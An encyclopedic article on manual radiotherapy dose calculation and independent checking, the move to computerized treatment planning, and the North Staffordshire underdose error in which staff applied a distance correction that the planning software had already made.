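# Loss of independent hand calculations as radiotherapy planning became computerized

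## How was a radiotherapy dose calculated and checked by hand?

Radiotherapy treats disease, mostly cancer, with ionising radiation. In its most common form, a machine outside the body aims a beam of high-energy X-rays or gamma rays at a tumour, and someone must first calculate how much radiation the machine should give. For decades, hospital staff did this calculation with pen, paper and tables of measurements, and a second member of staff repeated it before treatment began. From the 1970s, computers took over the calculation, and in many departments people stopped recalculating the results. Wrong doses could then go unnoticed for years. In North Staffordshire, England, 1,045 patients received too little radiation between 1982 and 1991.

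### From prescription to treatment

An oncologist, a cancer doctor, first prescribes a total dose in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation, and splits it into sessions called fractions. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*, a report on a 2015 accident in Edinburgh, gives the example of 30 Gy in 10 fractions of 3 Gy, one every weekday for two weeks. Planners usually calculate in centigray (cGy), hundredths of a gray, so each of those fractions is 300 cGy.

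According to Prado's *Clinical Dosimetry in Radiotherapy*, a set of teaching slides for technologists, a full prescription should include the site, the total dose, the dose per fraction, the number of fractions and how many are given each week, the type and energy of the radiation, the number and arrangement of beams, and the point or volume that is to receive the dose. The last item matters a great deal in the calculation because a point a few centimetres nearer the skin gets a noticeably higher dose.

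A planner, rather than the oncologist, normally turns this into machine settings. In many countries the planner is a dosimetrist, though in Britain the planner may be a radiographer or a physicist by training. Medical physicists measure the beams, keep the machines calibrated and are responsible for the tables the planner uses. Radiographers then position the patient and deliver the daily treatment using the planner's figures.

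A linear accelerator makes X-rays by speeding up electrons, and its dose is set in monitor units (MU). A detector in the head of the machine counts these units while the beam is on, and the beam stops at the set number. Cobalt machines, which hold a radioactive source, are set by treatment time instead. Both types of machine deliver what the radiographer enters, even if it is wrong. The planner calculates the number once for a whole course, so a mistake can repeat at every treatment session, or fraction. For this reason, Malisan (2019), in *Treatment Time / MU calculation in RT*, treats errors in monitor units as a particular concern.

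### Why a few per cent matters

The chance of destroying a tumour follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against dose. It is near zero at low doses, climbs steeply at intermediate doses, and is nearly 100% at very high doses. The chance of serious damage to nearby healthy tissue follows a similar curve. An oncologist picks a dose in the often narrow gap between the two curves, high enough to have a good chance of destroying the tumour but low enough to spare the patient the worst complications.

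Physicists express the steepness of such a curve as γ = D × dP/dD, where D is the dose and P the probability. γ is about the number of percentage points by which the probability changes when the dose changes by 1%. It is typically 2 to 4, according to lecture slides from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste. A dose 5% too low would then lower the probability of tumour control by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and a dose 10% too low would lower it by 20 to 40. The slides give a γ of 4.2 for one group of cancers of the larynx and 5.0 for another. These figures apply to the steep middle part of the curve. A 5% shortfall makes little difference to a patient whose tumour would have been controlled by a much smaller dose, but nobody can identify those patients in advance.

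Too high a dose is no safer than too low a one. *What accuracy is required and can be achieved in radiation therapy*, a review from the Catholic University of Louvain in Brussels, found that dose-response curves may in general be steeper for damage to normal tissue than for tumour control. From the two sets of curves, it derives a limit of 3.5% (one standard deviation) on the total uncertainty in the delivered dose.

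Others had arrived at similar figures. According to the ICTP slides, the requirement dates back to 1976, when the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements asked for the dose in the target to be right to within 5%. In 1983 Goitein read that 5% as one and a half standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 3.5%, and in 1984 Brahme got 3.3% from the steepness of the curves. A department's total uncertainty can therefore be perhaps 3.5%, including the uncertainty from machine calibration, daily patient positioning and beam measurements. An arithmetic error of 7% is twice that limit.

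Errors of that size sometimes have visible effects in patients. The same slides cite a case that Dutreix described in 1984, in which women with gynaecological tumours developed unexpected skin reactions and diarrhoea because an arithmetic error had made the dose wrong by 7 to 10%. Such reactions can reveal an overdose, but an underdose is much harder to notice at the bedside. A patient who gets 10% too little will, if anything, tolerate the treatment rather well, and a recurrence a year or two later looks like an ordinary treatment failure.

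### The calculation, step by step

Malisan points out that measuring the dose inside a patient is impractical and often impossible, so the planner has to infer it from measurements made elsewhere. Physicists took these measurements in a tank of water, which absorbs radiation much as soft tissue does, and recorded them in a data book with separate tables for each machine and beam energy. The whole book depended on one known dose. Prado reports that physicists at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas set each accelerator so that 1 MU delivered 1 cGy at the depth of greatest dose, in a beam that was usually 10 cm square, with the water surface 100 cm from the radiation source. That 100 cm is the source-to-skin distance (SSD), which some British reports call the focus-to-skin distance. The rest of the calculation corrects the known dose for differences between the patient and the tank.

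The planner first settles how much of the prescribed dose each beam should contribute. With two equal beams from opposite sides, each supplies half.

Then comes depth. The beam weakens as it passes through tissue, and the *percentage depth dose* is the dose at a given depth as a percentage of the greatest dose along the beam. For the common 6 MV X-ray beam the greatest dose lies about 1.5 cm below the skin, because the electrons that the X-rays knock loose travel forward some way before they stop. In one of Prado's examples 66.8% of it remains at 10 cm, so 200 cGy at the peak becomes 133.6 cGy at the tumour. The planner has to run this backwards. The Scottish Government report works through a tumour 10 cm deep with a depth dose of 70% and a prescription of 20 Gy in five fractions. The beam must then supply 20 ÷ 0.7 = 28.6 Gy at the top of its path, or 5.71 Gy in each fraction. Planners call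 this the given dose. (The report places it at the skin surface, which is a simplification for a beam that peaks deeper.)

Dividing the given dose by the machine's output gives the number of monitor units (MU). ICTP recommends in a different lecture setting the calibration to 1, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The output on the Edinburgh prescription sheet was 0.983 cGy per MU.

Field size changes the output because a wider beam scatters more radiation towards the point of interest, from both the head of the machine and the patient's body. The tables cover only square beams. For a rectangular beam, the planner looks up the *equivalent square*, the square beam that is scattered and weakened to the same extent. Its side is twice the rectangle's area divided by the sum of the rectangle's length and width, so a 20 by 18 cm beam counts as a 19 cm square.

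The planner also has to allow for any wedge in the beam. A wedge is a tapered filter that tilts the pattern of dose, which is useful where the body surface slopes or where two beams meet at an angle. The wedge absorbs part of the radiation, and the wedge factor is the fraction that gets through. This factor varies somewhat with field size and depth, so a careful department keeps more than one value per wedge. The plastic trays that hold shielding blocks need their own factor.

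The last correction is for distance. A beam spreads out as it travels, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance from the source. If the patient's skin is closer to the source than the distance at which physicists calibrated the machine, each monitor unit delivers a higher dose, and the planner needs fewer of them. Prado warns that people commonly confuse distance with depth. Each needs its own factor because the beam weakens with distance as it spreads and with depth as tissue absorbs it.

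Put together, for one beam:

MU = dose wanted from the beam ÷ (output × field-size factor × depth dose × wedge factor × distance factor)

For a point away from the middle of the beam, the denominator includes one more factor because the beam's strength varies across its width. Hand calculation is no longer the only method, but the National School of Healthcare Science's *Competency information* for British trainees still includes manual calculations from charts, allowing for factors such as field size, wedge factor and a change of distance.

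Suppose, for illustration, that one beam has to deliver 200 cGy at a depth where the depth dose is 86%. The output is 1 cGy per MU, the beam is the standard 10 cm square with no wedge, and the skin is 100 cm from the source. The beam needs 200 ÷ 0.86, or about 233 MU. A wedge that lets 70% of the beam through would raise that to about 332 MU. If the planner forgot the wedge factor, the patient would receive only 70% of the intended dose.

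If the patient is moved so that the skin is 90 cm from the source, the point of greatest dose, 1.5 cm down, is 91.5 cm from the source instead of 101.5 cm. The distance factor is (101.5 ÷ 91.5)², or 1.23, and dividing by this factor reduces the 233 MU to about 189. Without the correction, the patient would get 23% too much. Correcting twice, as happened in effect in North Staffordshire, would give the patient about 19% too little.

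Strictly, the depth dose also changes. Close to the source, the beam weakens faster with each centimetre, so a smaller share of the peak dose reaches the tumour. Planners corrected for this with the *Mayneord F factor*, which divides out the inverse-square effect at the old distance and multiplies in the effect at the new one. For a point 5 cm deep in the example, the depth dose drops from 86% to about 85.4%, and the answer becomes 190 MU instead of 189. Prado's example goes the other way, from 100 to 120 cm, and the depth dose at 10 cm rises from 66.8% to 68.5%, while the output per monitor unit falls by 30%. The large correction to output and the small correction to depth dose have the same origin and similar formulas, and somebody who confuses them, or assumes that one covers the other, can be wrong by a fifth.

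### Fixed distance and isocentric treatment

There are two ways to arrange several beams around a patient. In the older one, staff keep the skin at a fixed distance from the source, usually 100 cm, for every beam. The Edinburgh patient, whose neck needed a beam from each side, was treated this way. For the first beam, the skin on the right was 100 cm from the source. The machine head then swung round to the other side, and the radiographers moved the couch sideways until the skin on the left was also at 100 cm. The tables apply without a distance correction, but staff have to move and measure the patient again between beams.

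In isocentric treatment, the radiographers place the tumour, rather than the skin, at the point the machine rotates about, 100 cm from its source. The patient stays still while the head moves around them. This saves time in the treatment room and removes one chance of a positioning error.

Isocentric treatment also makes the arithmetic harder, because the skin is at a different distance for nearly every beam. If a tumour in the pelvis is 10 cm below the skin from the front and 18 cm from the side, the front beam has an SSD of 90 cm and the side beam 82 cm. A planner with tables made for 100 cm needs a distance factor of 1.23 for the first and 1.48 for the second, and then a small adjustment to each depth dose. Kumar says in lecture slides that percentage depth dose cannot be used for isocentric work because it depends so much on SSD, but Prado's use of the Mayneord factor shows that a planner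 can get an approximate answer from it, with more steps and more chances for error.

Physicists avoided this problem by measuring the *tissue-maximum ratio*, which compares the dose at a given depth with the dose at the depth of greatest dose, both measured at the same distance from the source and with the same beam size. The ratio does not depend on that distance, so one table works for every SSD. The planner must still measure the depth for each beam, and must use the beam size at the tumour instead of at the skin. An older quantity, the tissue-air ratio, compares the dose in tissue with the dose in air at the same point.

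Whether a distance factor is needed at all depends on how the department calibrates its machine. M.D. Anderson's convention, with the water surface at 100 cm, is one of two in common use. At the University of Maryland, physicists put the calibration point itself at 100 cm. Prado gives the rule for each combination, here with the figures for a 6 MV beam:

| Calibration | Treatment | Depth table | Distance factor |
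|---|---|---|---|
| Water surface at 100 cm | Skin at 100 cm | Percentage depth dose | None |
| Water surface at 100 cm | Isocentric | Tissue-maximum ratio | (101.5 ÷ 100)² = 1.030 |
| Calibration point at 100 cm | Skin at 100 cm | Percentage depth dose | (100 ÷ 101.5)² = 0.971 |
| Calibration point at 100 cm | Isocentric | Tissue-maximum ratio | None |

A planner who moved from one hospital to the other and kept the old habit would be 3% out for every patient.

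In Prado's practice problem for an isocentric calculation, a patient needs 300 cGy to the middle of the brain from two equal beams, one from each side. Each field is 20 by 18 cm and the head is 16 cm wide, so each beam must deliver 150 cGy at a depth of 8 cm. The table values are looked up for the equivalent square field, which is 19 cm on a side. With illustrative values of 1.06 for the field-size factor and 0.87 for the tissue-maximum ratio, each beam needs 150 ÷ (1.06 × 0.87), or about 163 MU.

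That calculation takes a few minutes, and the brain is an easy case. Besides calculating monitor units, the planner had to know the dose in the healthy tissue around the tumour. Malisan writes that from the 1940s clinics could measure *isodose charts*, which map a single beam with lines joining points of equal dose. To combine three or four beams, the planner laid the charts over a drawing of the patient's cross-section, added up the doses point by point and drew new lines through the totals. Changing the angle of one beam meant repeating much of this work.

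Hand calculations treated the patient as a flat-sided block of water, with rough corrections or none for lung, bone and the curve of the body. Malisan cites a comparison of nearly 13,500 treatment beams in which hand calculations from look-up tables differed from a modern planning system by 1% on average for simple arrangements, and by up to 3% for complicated ones. A hand calculation of the monitor units for an ordinary beam was therefore accurate enough to expose an error of 5 or 10% in someone else's figure.

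### What a second person could find

A colleague checked the calculation by repeating it from the prescription. This works well against slips such as misplacing a decimal point, reading the row for 9 cm when the depth is 8 cm, or using the factor for the wrong wedge. If two people each make such a slip in one calculation out of a hundred, and their slips are independent, both will go wrong in one calculation out of ten thousand, and even then they will seldom get the same wrong number. When their answers differ, someone looks for the reason.

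The arithmetic depends entirely on that "if". In Edinburgh it failed. The prescription was 20 Gy in five fractions to a point 5.5 cm deep, where the depth dose is 82.6%. The hospital's written procedure told planners to double the depth dose for two opposed beams, to 165.2%, and divide the prescribed dose by that, which gives 12.1 Gy for each side. The first radiographer forgot to double it and got 24.2 Gy, which came to 493 MU per beam per fraction. The right figure was about 246. A second radiographer then did the calculation separately, with the same method, left out the same step and got the same result. It was on a loose sheet of paper that went straight into the bin, as was normal there, so the investigators could not look at it. (Checking software did disagree with the two of them, and what the staff made of that belongs with the story of such software.)

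Planners could also get the same answer by halving the prescribed dose first and leaving the depth dose alone. A planner who forgot to halve it would also end up with double the dose. But forgetting to halve and forgetting to double are different mistakes, so two people using different methods would be less likely to both go wrong than two people using the same method, who could both make the same mistake.

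Sharing data weakens a check more than sharing a method does, because even careful calculation can't reveal an error in the data. If the physicist has measured a wedge factor wrongly or calibrated the machine 5% too high, both planners copy the wrong number from the same book and get the same wrong dose, and the error recurs with later patients. The same happens if both planners are mistaken about which calibration convention the department uses, or whether an earlier step has already corrected for distance.

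A fully independent check therefore needs a second person who does not see the first answer, and preferably a different method and separate data. When a computer produces the first answer, Malisan asks for a second calculation for every plan, if possible one that shares neither the planning system's beam data nor its algorithm. Malisan cites a comparison of a planning system's monitor units with figures calculated from tissue-maximum ratio tables. Physicists found systematic discrepancies of up to 5% and traced them to faults that a second run of the planning system would have repeated, including a mistake in converting coordinates and a poor model of the scatter from the machine head.

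Even a fully independent calculation can't catch errors made outside the calculation. If the oncologist wrote down the wrong dose, or the radiographers set the patient up at 90 cm when the calculation was for 100 cm, the patient would get the wrong dose even if both planners had calculated correctly. A measurement on the patient during treatment can catch some of these errors. The International Commission on Radiological Protection reviewed 46 accidents and incidents in external radiotherapy and attributed 28% of them to planning and dose calculation. It concluded that independent verification and systematic measurement on patients could have prevented many of them.

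Staff who did the calculation every day also had an unwritten safeguard in knowing roughly what the answer should be. On a machine that gives about 1 cGy per MU, the number of monitor units for an open beam at 100 cm should be somewhat higher than the dose in centigray, perhaps a fifth higher at a depth of about 5 cm, because some of the radiation never reaches the tumour. An experienced planner would therefore expect about 240 MU for 200 cGy and would question 493 MU. A wedge or an unusually deep tumour could explain the higher figure, but if there is neither, the number is wrong. A number of monitor units below the prescribed dose in centigray would also look odd unless the patient was close to the source.

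This instinct is good for catching errors of a third or a half but nearly useless for errors of 5%, which look like normal differences between patients. It can also fail, as it did when the Edinburgh radiographers did the calculation by hand and still accepted the wrong figure of 493. Nobody knows how often it protected a patient, because accident reports rarely recorded figures that a colleague questioned and corrected before the first fraction.

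## How did computers take over the calculation, and what happened to the hand check?

Computers first took over adding up the isodose charts of several beams, the slowest part of a planner's work. Hospitals calculated monitor units on paper for much longer, and many still calculated them separately from the planning system in 2000. Hand calculation therefore disappeared in stages over some forty years, and a department could stop doing one calculation by hand while still doing another.

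| Period | What the computer calculated | What staff did by hand | Could a person reproduce the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 to the 1970s | Dose pattern in one slice of the body | Patient outline, beam data, monitor units or treatment time | Yes for simple plans, but slowly |
| 1980s and 1990s | Dose throughout a volume, and increasingly the monitor units | A check of the monitor units at one point | At one point, usually to within a few per cent |
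| From 1994, for modulated beams | Beam intensities, monitor units and dose | Measurements and review of the plan | Not in any practical time |

The periods overlap because hospitals changed at different speeds. *The development of accurate and high quality radiotherapy treatment delivery* (Griffiths, 2010) describes British practice in the 1980s, when planners worked on a flat cross-section and computer-controlled planning was still under development. Radiographers painted marks 8 to 10 mm thick on the patient's skin in gentian violet, lined up the beam with them, and straightened the patient by eye.

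### Adding up the beams by machine

In 1954 K. C. Tsien, of Memorial Hospital in New York, tried planning treatments on accounting machines, with IBM's backing. Tsien stored the dose data for each beam on punched cards. An operator selected the cards for the chosen beams, and the machine added up the doses. Anyone who doubted a figure on the printout could add the same numbers on paper. The British Institute of Radiology's *1950s radiotherapy physics* calls the manual method long and laborious and treats Tsien's August 1955 paper as a milestone.

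Automated calculation helped greatly with rotational treatment, in which the machine moves around the patient with the beam on. A planner working by hand has to treat the arc as a long series of fixed beams. Nelson (1972), in *Computerized treatment planning and inhomogeneities*, recalls that Tsien's system could calculate the dose in one plane for such a treatment in a realistic time and with fairly good accuracy.

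By then Nelson was using a large IBM computer at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, for corrections that were hard to make on paper. For one patient with cervical cancer, the program predicted an even dose across the pelvis when it used only the outline of the body. When Nelson included the treatment table, which absorbs part of the beam as the machine passes beneath it, the predicted dose became uneven. If part of the pelvis received 40 Gy, the bladder and rectum would receive about 47 Gy. Staff installed a new table top made of thin plastic sheet, and the dose became nearly even again.

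In a plan for cancer of the oesophagus, the program accounted for 15 objects, including the lungs, ribs, spine and table. Nelson wrote that it would be "physically impossible and unrealistic" to expect anyone to do this by hand. So even in the early 1970s, computers produced some dose maps that nobody could recalculate on paper. A planner could still recalculate the dose at a single point, along with the monitor units or treatment time.

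Smaller computers brought computerized planning into the radiotherapy department. The Bernard Becker Medical Library's *Jerome R. Cox Jr. Papers Open for Research* traces one of them to a 1965 class at Washington University in St. Louis, where a student, Bill Gerth, wrote an interactive planning program. The university's Biomedical Computer Laboratory developed this into a machine called the Programmed Console and lent it to several cancer centres. According to the laboratory's progress report for 1967–68, the program first drew a rough dose map and could then recalculate it at four times the accuracy, which took sixteen times as long. A life-size plot took 5 to 10 minutes, but a technician could make it afterwards. A radiotherapist could therefore try several plans at one sitting, whereas a planner working by hand had good reason to stop at the first acceptable one.

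The centres that tried the console complained that the isodose lines looked distorted when the screen showed a large area. The engineers had intended that view only as an approximation, but they improved it. The testers presumably noticed the distortion because they knew what the measured charts looked like. The program's beam data also came from those charts. Staff either read the doses off with a ruler and desk calculator or traced the lines with an electronic pointer. The engineers accepted the copied data if they matched the chart to within 1% in dose or 2 mm in position. An error in the chart would have affected both the computer and hand calculations.

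A year later the Biomedical Computer Laboratory judged the program accurate and fast enough for routine clinical practice. Bortfeld and Orton, in *Computerized Treatment Planning and the Development of Modern External Beam Radiotherapy*, date the first commercial planning system, the RAD 8, to 1968. They give the same year for the PC-12, which the Artronix Corporation based on the St. Louis console. Hospitals without their own system could use Memorial Hospital's, sending data and receiving results by telephone. Computerized planning became widely available in the 1970s, at first only in two dimensions.

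### From one slice to the whole volume

When planning was two-dimensional, planners measured the patient's shape with solder wire, special contouring devices and ordinary X-ray films (Rothenberg, Mohan, Van Dyk and colleagues, *Evolution of Radiation Treatment Planning*, 2014). Computed tomography (CT), introduced in 1972, gave them a stack of cross-sections showing the organs. Several hospitals wrote their own three-dimensional planning programs over the next decade, and in 1984 the US National Cancer Institute brought four centres together to evaluate such planning. Planners could now view the tumour from the beam's direction and shape the beam to fit it. According to Rothenberg and colleagues, these plans covered the tumour significantly better and spared more healthy tissue, which made formal trials of higher doses possible.

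The main argument for computerization is that it allowed better dose distributions than planners could have produced with paper charts, however carefully they worked. Computers also removed many arithmetic errors, but the errors that remained were harder to see because a fault in the program affected every plan of the same type.

Starkschall, Steadham and colleagues (2000), in *On the need for monitor unit calculations*, found several such faults at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center when they compared two planning systems with calculations from tables. Their study is the source of the 5% discrepancies that Malisan cites. The hospital's own program, COPPERPlan, gave the right monitor units when the skin was 100 cm from the source but was off by up to 2.5% at other distances. In Pinnacle, a commercial system, the result depended on the order in which the planner queued the beams. To save time,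 the program calculated certain energy data for the first beam and reused them for the rest. A steeply wedged beam calculated after an open one could therefore be 5% wrong, and when the physicists reversed the order, the error moved to the open beams. The manufacturer found the cause within a week.

Many departments compared only the shape of the dose pattern when they commissioned a system. That check would have missed these faults because the pattern shows relative dose. It can look right while the monitor units, which set the absolute dose, are wrong.

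### How far a hand calculation can follow

Checking the dose at one point is enough for a simple beam because physicists have already measured how the dose varies across the rest of it. If an open, square beam gives the right dose 10 cm deep on its central axis, standard charts give the dose everywhere else in a water-like body. An error in the monitor units changes the dose at every point by the same percentage, so a calculation at any one of them will reveal it.

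Shielding blocks make this less exact because they remove part of the beam and the radiation that part would have scattered towards the tumour. Planners can then no longer work out the equivalent square from the field's length and width. They can instead use the *Clarkson method*, which divides the irregular field into narrow slices around the point of interest. Each slice scatters like a slice of a circular field with the same radius, so the planner looks up the scatter for each radius and averages the results. Slices of 10 degrees require 36 look-ups for one point in one beam, which is tedious but possible.

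Chan, Russell and colleagues (2002), in *Comparison of monitor unit calculations performed with a 3D computerized planning system*, reported the comparison of some 13,500 beams that Malisan cites. Over three and a half years, their hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, treated patients with the planning system's monitor units and checked every beam with a table-based calculation, using separately measured data. The two calculations agreed closely for the prostate, where the skin is nearly flat and the beams nearly square. The planning system's figure was 1% higher on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.5%. Agreement was weaker for the breast, where the system's figures for individual beams ranged from 4.6% lower to 7.7% higher.

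The average difference of 3% for complicated treatments came from beams aimed just above the collarbone. Chan and colleagues replanned 17 of these patients, removing one complication at a time. Without wedges, the average difference for the front beams fell from 2.8% to 2.4%. A flat body surface and no shielding lowered it to 1.6%, and further simplifications lowered it to 1.1%, about the same as for the prostate. The differences came from several small approximations adding up, not from mistakes, and Chan and colleagues concluded that a department should tolerate larger differences for complicated treatments before it investigates. But a real error of 3 or 4% can then go unnoticed.

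Both calculations in Hamilton treated the body as having uniform density, so their agreement does not show that the dose was right for treatments through the lung, which is mostly air. If a tumour lies 15 cm deep and 8 cm of the path is lung with 30% of the density of water, the beam weakens about as much as it would in 9.4 cm of water. The tumour then gets about a fifth more dose than the tables give for 15 cm. A planner can measure the lung on a CT image and look up the dose for 9.4 cm instead. This corrects for most of the difference in absorption but not for the change in scatter, and the planner must repeat the measurement for every beam.

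### Modulated beams

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), each beam is stronger in some places than in others. A linear accelerator usually varies the intensity with a *multileaf collimator*, a set of thin metal leaves that slide in and out of the beam. The leaves either form a series of small shapes, called segments, or keep moving while the beam is on. According to Bortfeld and Orton, Baylor College of Medicine in Houston treated the first IMRT patient in 1994, using an add-on device with leaves that were either open or shut. Memorial Sloan Kettering followed in 1995 with moving leaves.

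The order of planning also changed. Previously, a planner chose the beam shapes and monitor units, and the computer calculated the resulting dose. For IMRT, the planner specifies the desired tumour dose and the limits for nearby organs. The program then searches for beam intensities that come close to meeting them, and nobody has particular intensities in mind beforehand.

In principle, the dose at a point is still a sum. As Xing sets it out in lecture slides, a checker adds the contributions of all the segments:

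D = MU₁ × d₁ + MU₂ × d₂ + … + MUₙ × dₙ

Here MU₁ is the number of monitor units for the first segment and d₁ is the dose that each of those units gives at the chosen point. The values of d are hard to find because many segments are small, irregular and away from the middle of the beam, where standard tables are least useful. Some segments do not cover the point and contribute only scatter and leakage. A plan with seven beams of ten segments each, for example, has 70 values of d. If each took five minutes to find, a planner would need almost six hours to check one point in one patient.

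The planner would also learn less from a hand calculation than before, because the dose in a modulated beam varies from place to place by design, and a correct figure at one point no longer guarantees the dose a few centimetres away. *Optimized point dose measurement for monitor unit verification*, a 2010 paper, describes the manual process as almost impossible because of the many fields and irregular segments.

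With IMRT, planners also lost their sense of how many monitor units (MU) were plausible. Tsai, Engler and Liu (2002), in *Quasi‐independent monitor unit calculation for intensity modulated sequential tomotherapy*, point out that this treatment uses many more monitor units than a conventional one, and that the relation between monitor units and dose is obscure. An experienced planner who would have questioned 493 MU for an open beam doesn't know what number to expect for a modulated one.

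Independent checking was still possible. Kung, Chen and Kuchnir (2000), in *A monitor unit verification calculation in intensity modulated radiotherapy*, showed that a modified Clarkson method could give a simple and accurate check. Tsai and colleagues checked 41 beams from 14 patients with their own method, and every result fell within 5% of the plan. In a set of slides, Xing recommends using a computer for the check because the problem is complex.

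The other option was for staff to deliver the patient's plan to a phantom, a block or tank that stands in for the body, and compare the measured dose with the calculated one. This tests the treatment machine as well as the dose calculation, but it takes time and can miss errors. *Comparison of dose calculated by an intensity modulated radiotherapy treatment planning system* gives the example of a wrongly drawn patient outline, where the phantom measurement may still agree with the plan.

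### What guidance asked for

Professional guidance called for independent checks of the computer's calculations. In 1994, Task Group 40 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) recommended an independent calculation of the dose at one point in the plan, and said that staff should resolve any difference above 5% before starting or continuing treatment. In AAPM's *Quality assurance for clinical radiotherapy treatment planning* (1998), Task Group 53 explained that three-dimensional planning systems had become complex enough to need comprehensive guidelines. Chan and colleagues cite that report in support of extensive tests of monitor units during commissioning, and add that good practice also requires a second, independent calculation for every patient. In 2021, AAPM's Task Group 219 still called independent verification a mainstay of quality assurance.

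An independent check did not require pen and paper, and by 2000 many "hand calculations" were done by computer. The hand calculation in Hamilton was a program the department had written. Leszczynski and Dunscombe (2000), in *Independent corroboration of monitor unit calculations*, reported agreement to within 1% between a planning system and what they called straightforward but detailed computer-based calculations. Mihailidis (2001), in *Comment on "Independent corroboration of monitor unit calculations"*, noted that their hand calculation was an Excel spreadsheet and objected that they had not explained the treatment set-ups they were comparing. A spreadsheet with its own data can be a good independent check, but its user types in the field size and depth and may never look at the factors.

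These papers show that careful departments kept checking, but the papers are poor evidence of usual practice, because a department that had stopped recalculating had little reason to write about it.

### Three different losses

"Loss of hand calculation" covers three changes, any of which can happen without the others. Hand calculation stopped being the main method of planning, many places stopped using it as a check, and some staff no longer knew what the program had already included.

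Replacing hand calculation as the main method was mostly a gain. Patients got better plans, and planners spent less time on arithmetic that a machine does more reliably. The change did not require anyone to stop checking. At M.D. Anderson, Starkschall and colleagues even suggest the reverse check, using the planning system to verify monitor units calculated outside it.

Departments gave up the hand check separately from adopting computers, sometimes without ever deciding to. For ordinary beams, the technical case for dropping it was weak, since table-based calculations in Hamilton stayed within a few per cent of the planning system throughout the period. A department that dropped these calculations saved some minutes per patient but lost its protection against a large error. For modulated beams, departments had to give up the manual check and decide what would replace it.

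Good arithmetic does not prevent a planner from losing track of what the program has already included. Of the two systems at M.D. Anderson, Pinnacle gave the number of monitor units, while COPPERPlan gave a "beam weight" that already allowed for depth, distance, blocks and wedges. The planner then worked out the monitor units from the beam weight as if for a plain, open beam. If a planner used to conventional calculation divided by the wedge factor again, a patient treated through a wedge that lets through 70% of the beam would receive a dose 43% too high.

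A program's features can also change between versions. In 1968 the engineers in St. Louis revised their program so that users could alter a beam's source-to-skin distance, which let them plan with every beam at a fixed distance from the tumour. Users who had worked around the earlier version's limits then had to learn to stop. In North Staffordshire, staff caused the damage by continuing, out of habit, to make a distance correction by hand that their new computer was already making.

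An independent check catches this sort of mistake only if it doesn't start from the computer's printout, because a second person who applies the same extra correction to the printout will agree with the first. Someone who works from the prescription through the tables to the monitor units will get a different number, even if they know nothing about the program.

### The Chief Medical Officer's warning

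England's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, discussed computerized planning in the annual report for 2006. Digital Health's *CMO flags up issues with computerised radiotherapy* (2007) quotes Donaldson as writing that lack of training was central to many radiotherapy accidents. New systems were increasingly complex and had features that staff might not know, and upgrades added to the difficulty. Systems also differed from one another, with no standard one across the country, so what a radiographer had learned in one hospital might not apply in the next. Donaldson used North Staffordshire as an example.

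Donaldson was also troubled by how long errors lasted. In every case in the report, nothing stopped the error once it had begun, and staff often discovered such errors by chance. Donaldson described the harm as small in proportion to some four million doses a year, but preventable.

Digital Health lists continuing training, open reporting of incidents and measurement of the dose as remedies. Donaldson favoured *in-vivo dosimetry*, in which staff measure the radiation the patient receives at the first fraction and correct later fractions if the dose is wrong. British hospitals did not commonly do this at the time. Staff could instead deliver a trial dose with no patient in the room, which would allow them to catch an error before the first fraction.

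## What happened in North Staffordshire between 1982 and 1991?

Until 1982, radiotherapy staff at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent calculated doses by hand. They treated most patients with the skin 100 cm from the source and rarely gave isocentric treatments, which were cumbersome to calculate on paper. The most complete short account of what followed is *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, a training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

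When a patient occasionally had to be treated at another distance, the radiographers worked out a correction factor from the actual source-to-skin distance (SSD) and applied it to their result. This was correct for results from the tables, but nobody had written the procedure down.

The hospital bought a computerized planning system in 1981 and, after some preliminary testing, began using it for patients in autumn 1982. Because the program made isocentric treatments much easier to calculate, the department began giving more of them. The mistake began with the first isocentric plan. According to *Major accidents in radiotherapy related to treatment planning*, a set of training slides, the radiographers who received that plan assumed they should apply their usual correction for a non-standard source-to-skin distance. A hospital physicist approved this. None of them realised that the program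 had already made the correction properly.

The assumption was reasonable for people who had learned the work from tables, where leaving out the correction would overdose an isocentric patient. The radiographers may have thought they were preventing such an overdose. After the physicist agreed, staff repeated the extra step for every isocentric patient for about nine years.

Newspapers placed the error in the computer program. The Independent's *Physicist in cancer error is reinstated* (1992) reported that the unnecessary correction had been programmed into the computer, and an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, *Computer error blamed for cancer deaths* (1993), referred to errors in a computer program. The IAEA's account, in which the program was correct and staff applied an extra factor by hand, is more convincing because it draws on the clinical review of the case and agrees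 with *Accident prevention in radiotherapy* (2007). The difference affects the remedy, because if staff applied the factor by hand, a hospital that tested only the program would have found nothing wrong with it.

Several weaknesses in the department made the mistake more likely. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, a 2008 report by the Royal College of Radiologists and other British professional bodies, describes an anonymous "Centre B" that is evidently North Staffordshire. The report lists incomplete commissioning of the planning computer, too few staff, a lack of training in the new way of working, and unclear protocols and responsibilities. The unwritten correction was a particular problem when the computer arrived, because staff had no written procedure to check line by line for steps the program now did.

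The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned of this type of failure in a review of five accidents involving computers, which affected 108 patients over eight years. It said systematic errors can occur when a user misunderstands a program and keeps using its output in manual calculations.

### How large was the underdose?

The size of the error follows from the geometry. In an isocentric treatment of a tumour *d* centimetres deep, the skin is 100 − *d* cm from the source, and the point of greatest dose for a 6 MV beam is at 101.5 − *d*. If the physicists calibrated the machine with the skin at 100 cm, the distance factor is

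F = (101.5 ÷ (101.5 − d))²

A planner working from the tables should divide the uncorrected number of monitor units (MU) by F once. The program had already done so, and the radiographers divided by F again. Since the dose is proportional to the monitor units, the patient received 1/F of the intended dose, and the shortfall was

underdose = 1 − ((101.5 − d) ÷ 101.5)²

For small depths this is close to 2% for every centimetre. *Errors in radiation oncology*, a study of how such mistakes arise, gives the same 2% per centimetre as a rule of thumb for the effect of distance on dose. The following figures are an illustration for one beam and do not come from patients' records:

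| Depth of tumour | Skin distance | Factor F | Underdose if applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 97.5 cm | 1.05 | 5% |
| 5 cm | 95 cm | 1.11 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 90 cm | 1.23 | 19% |
| 15 cm | 85 cm | 1.38 | 27% |
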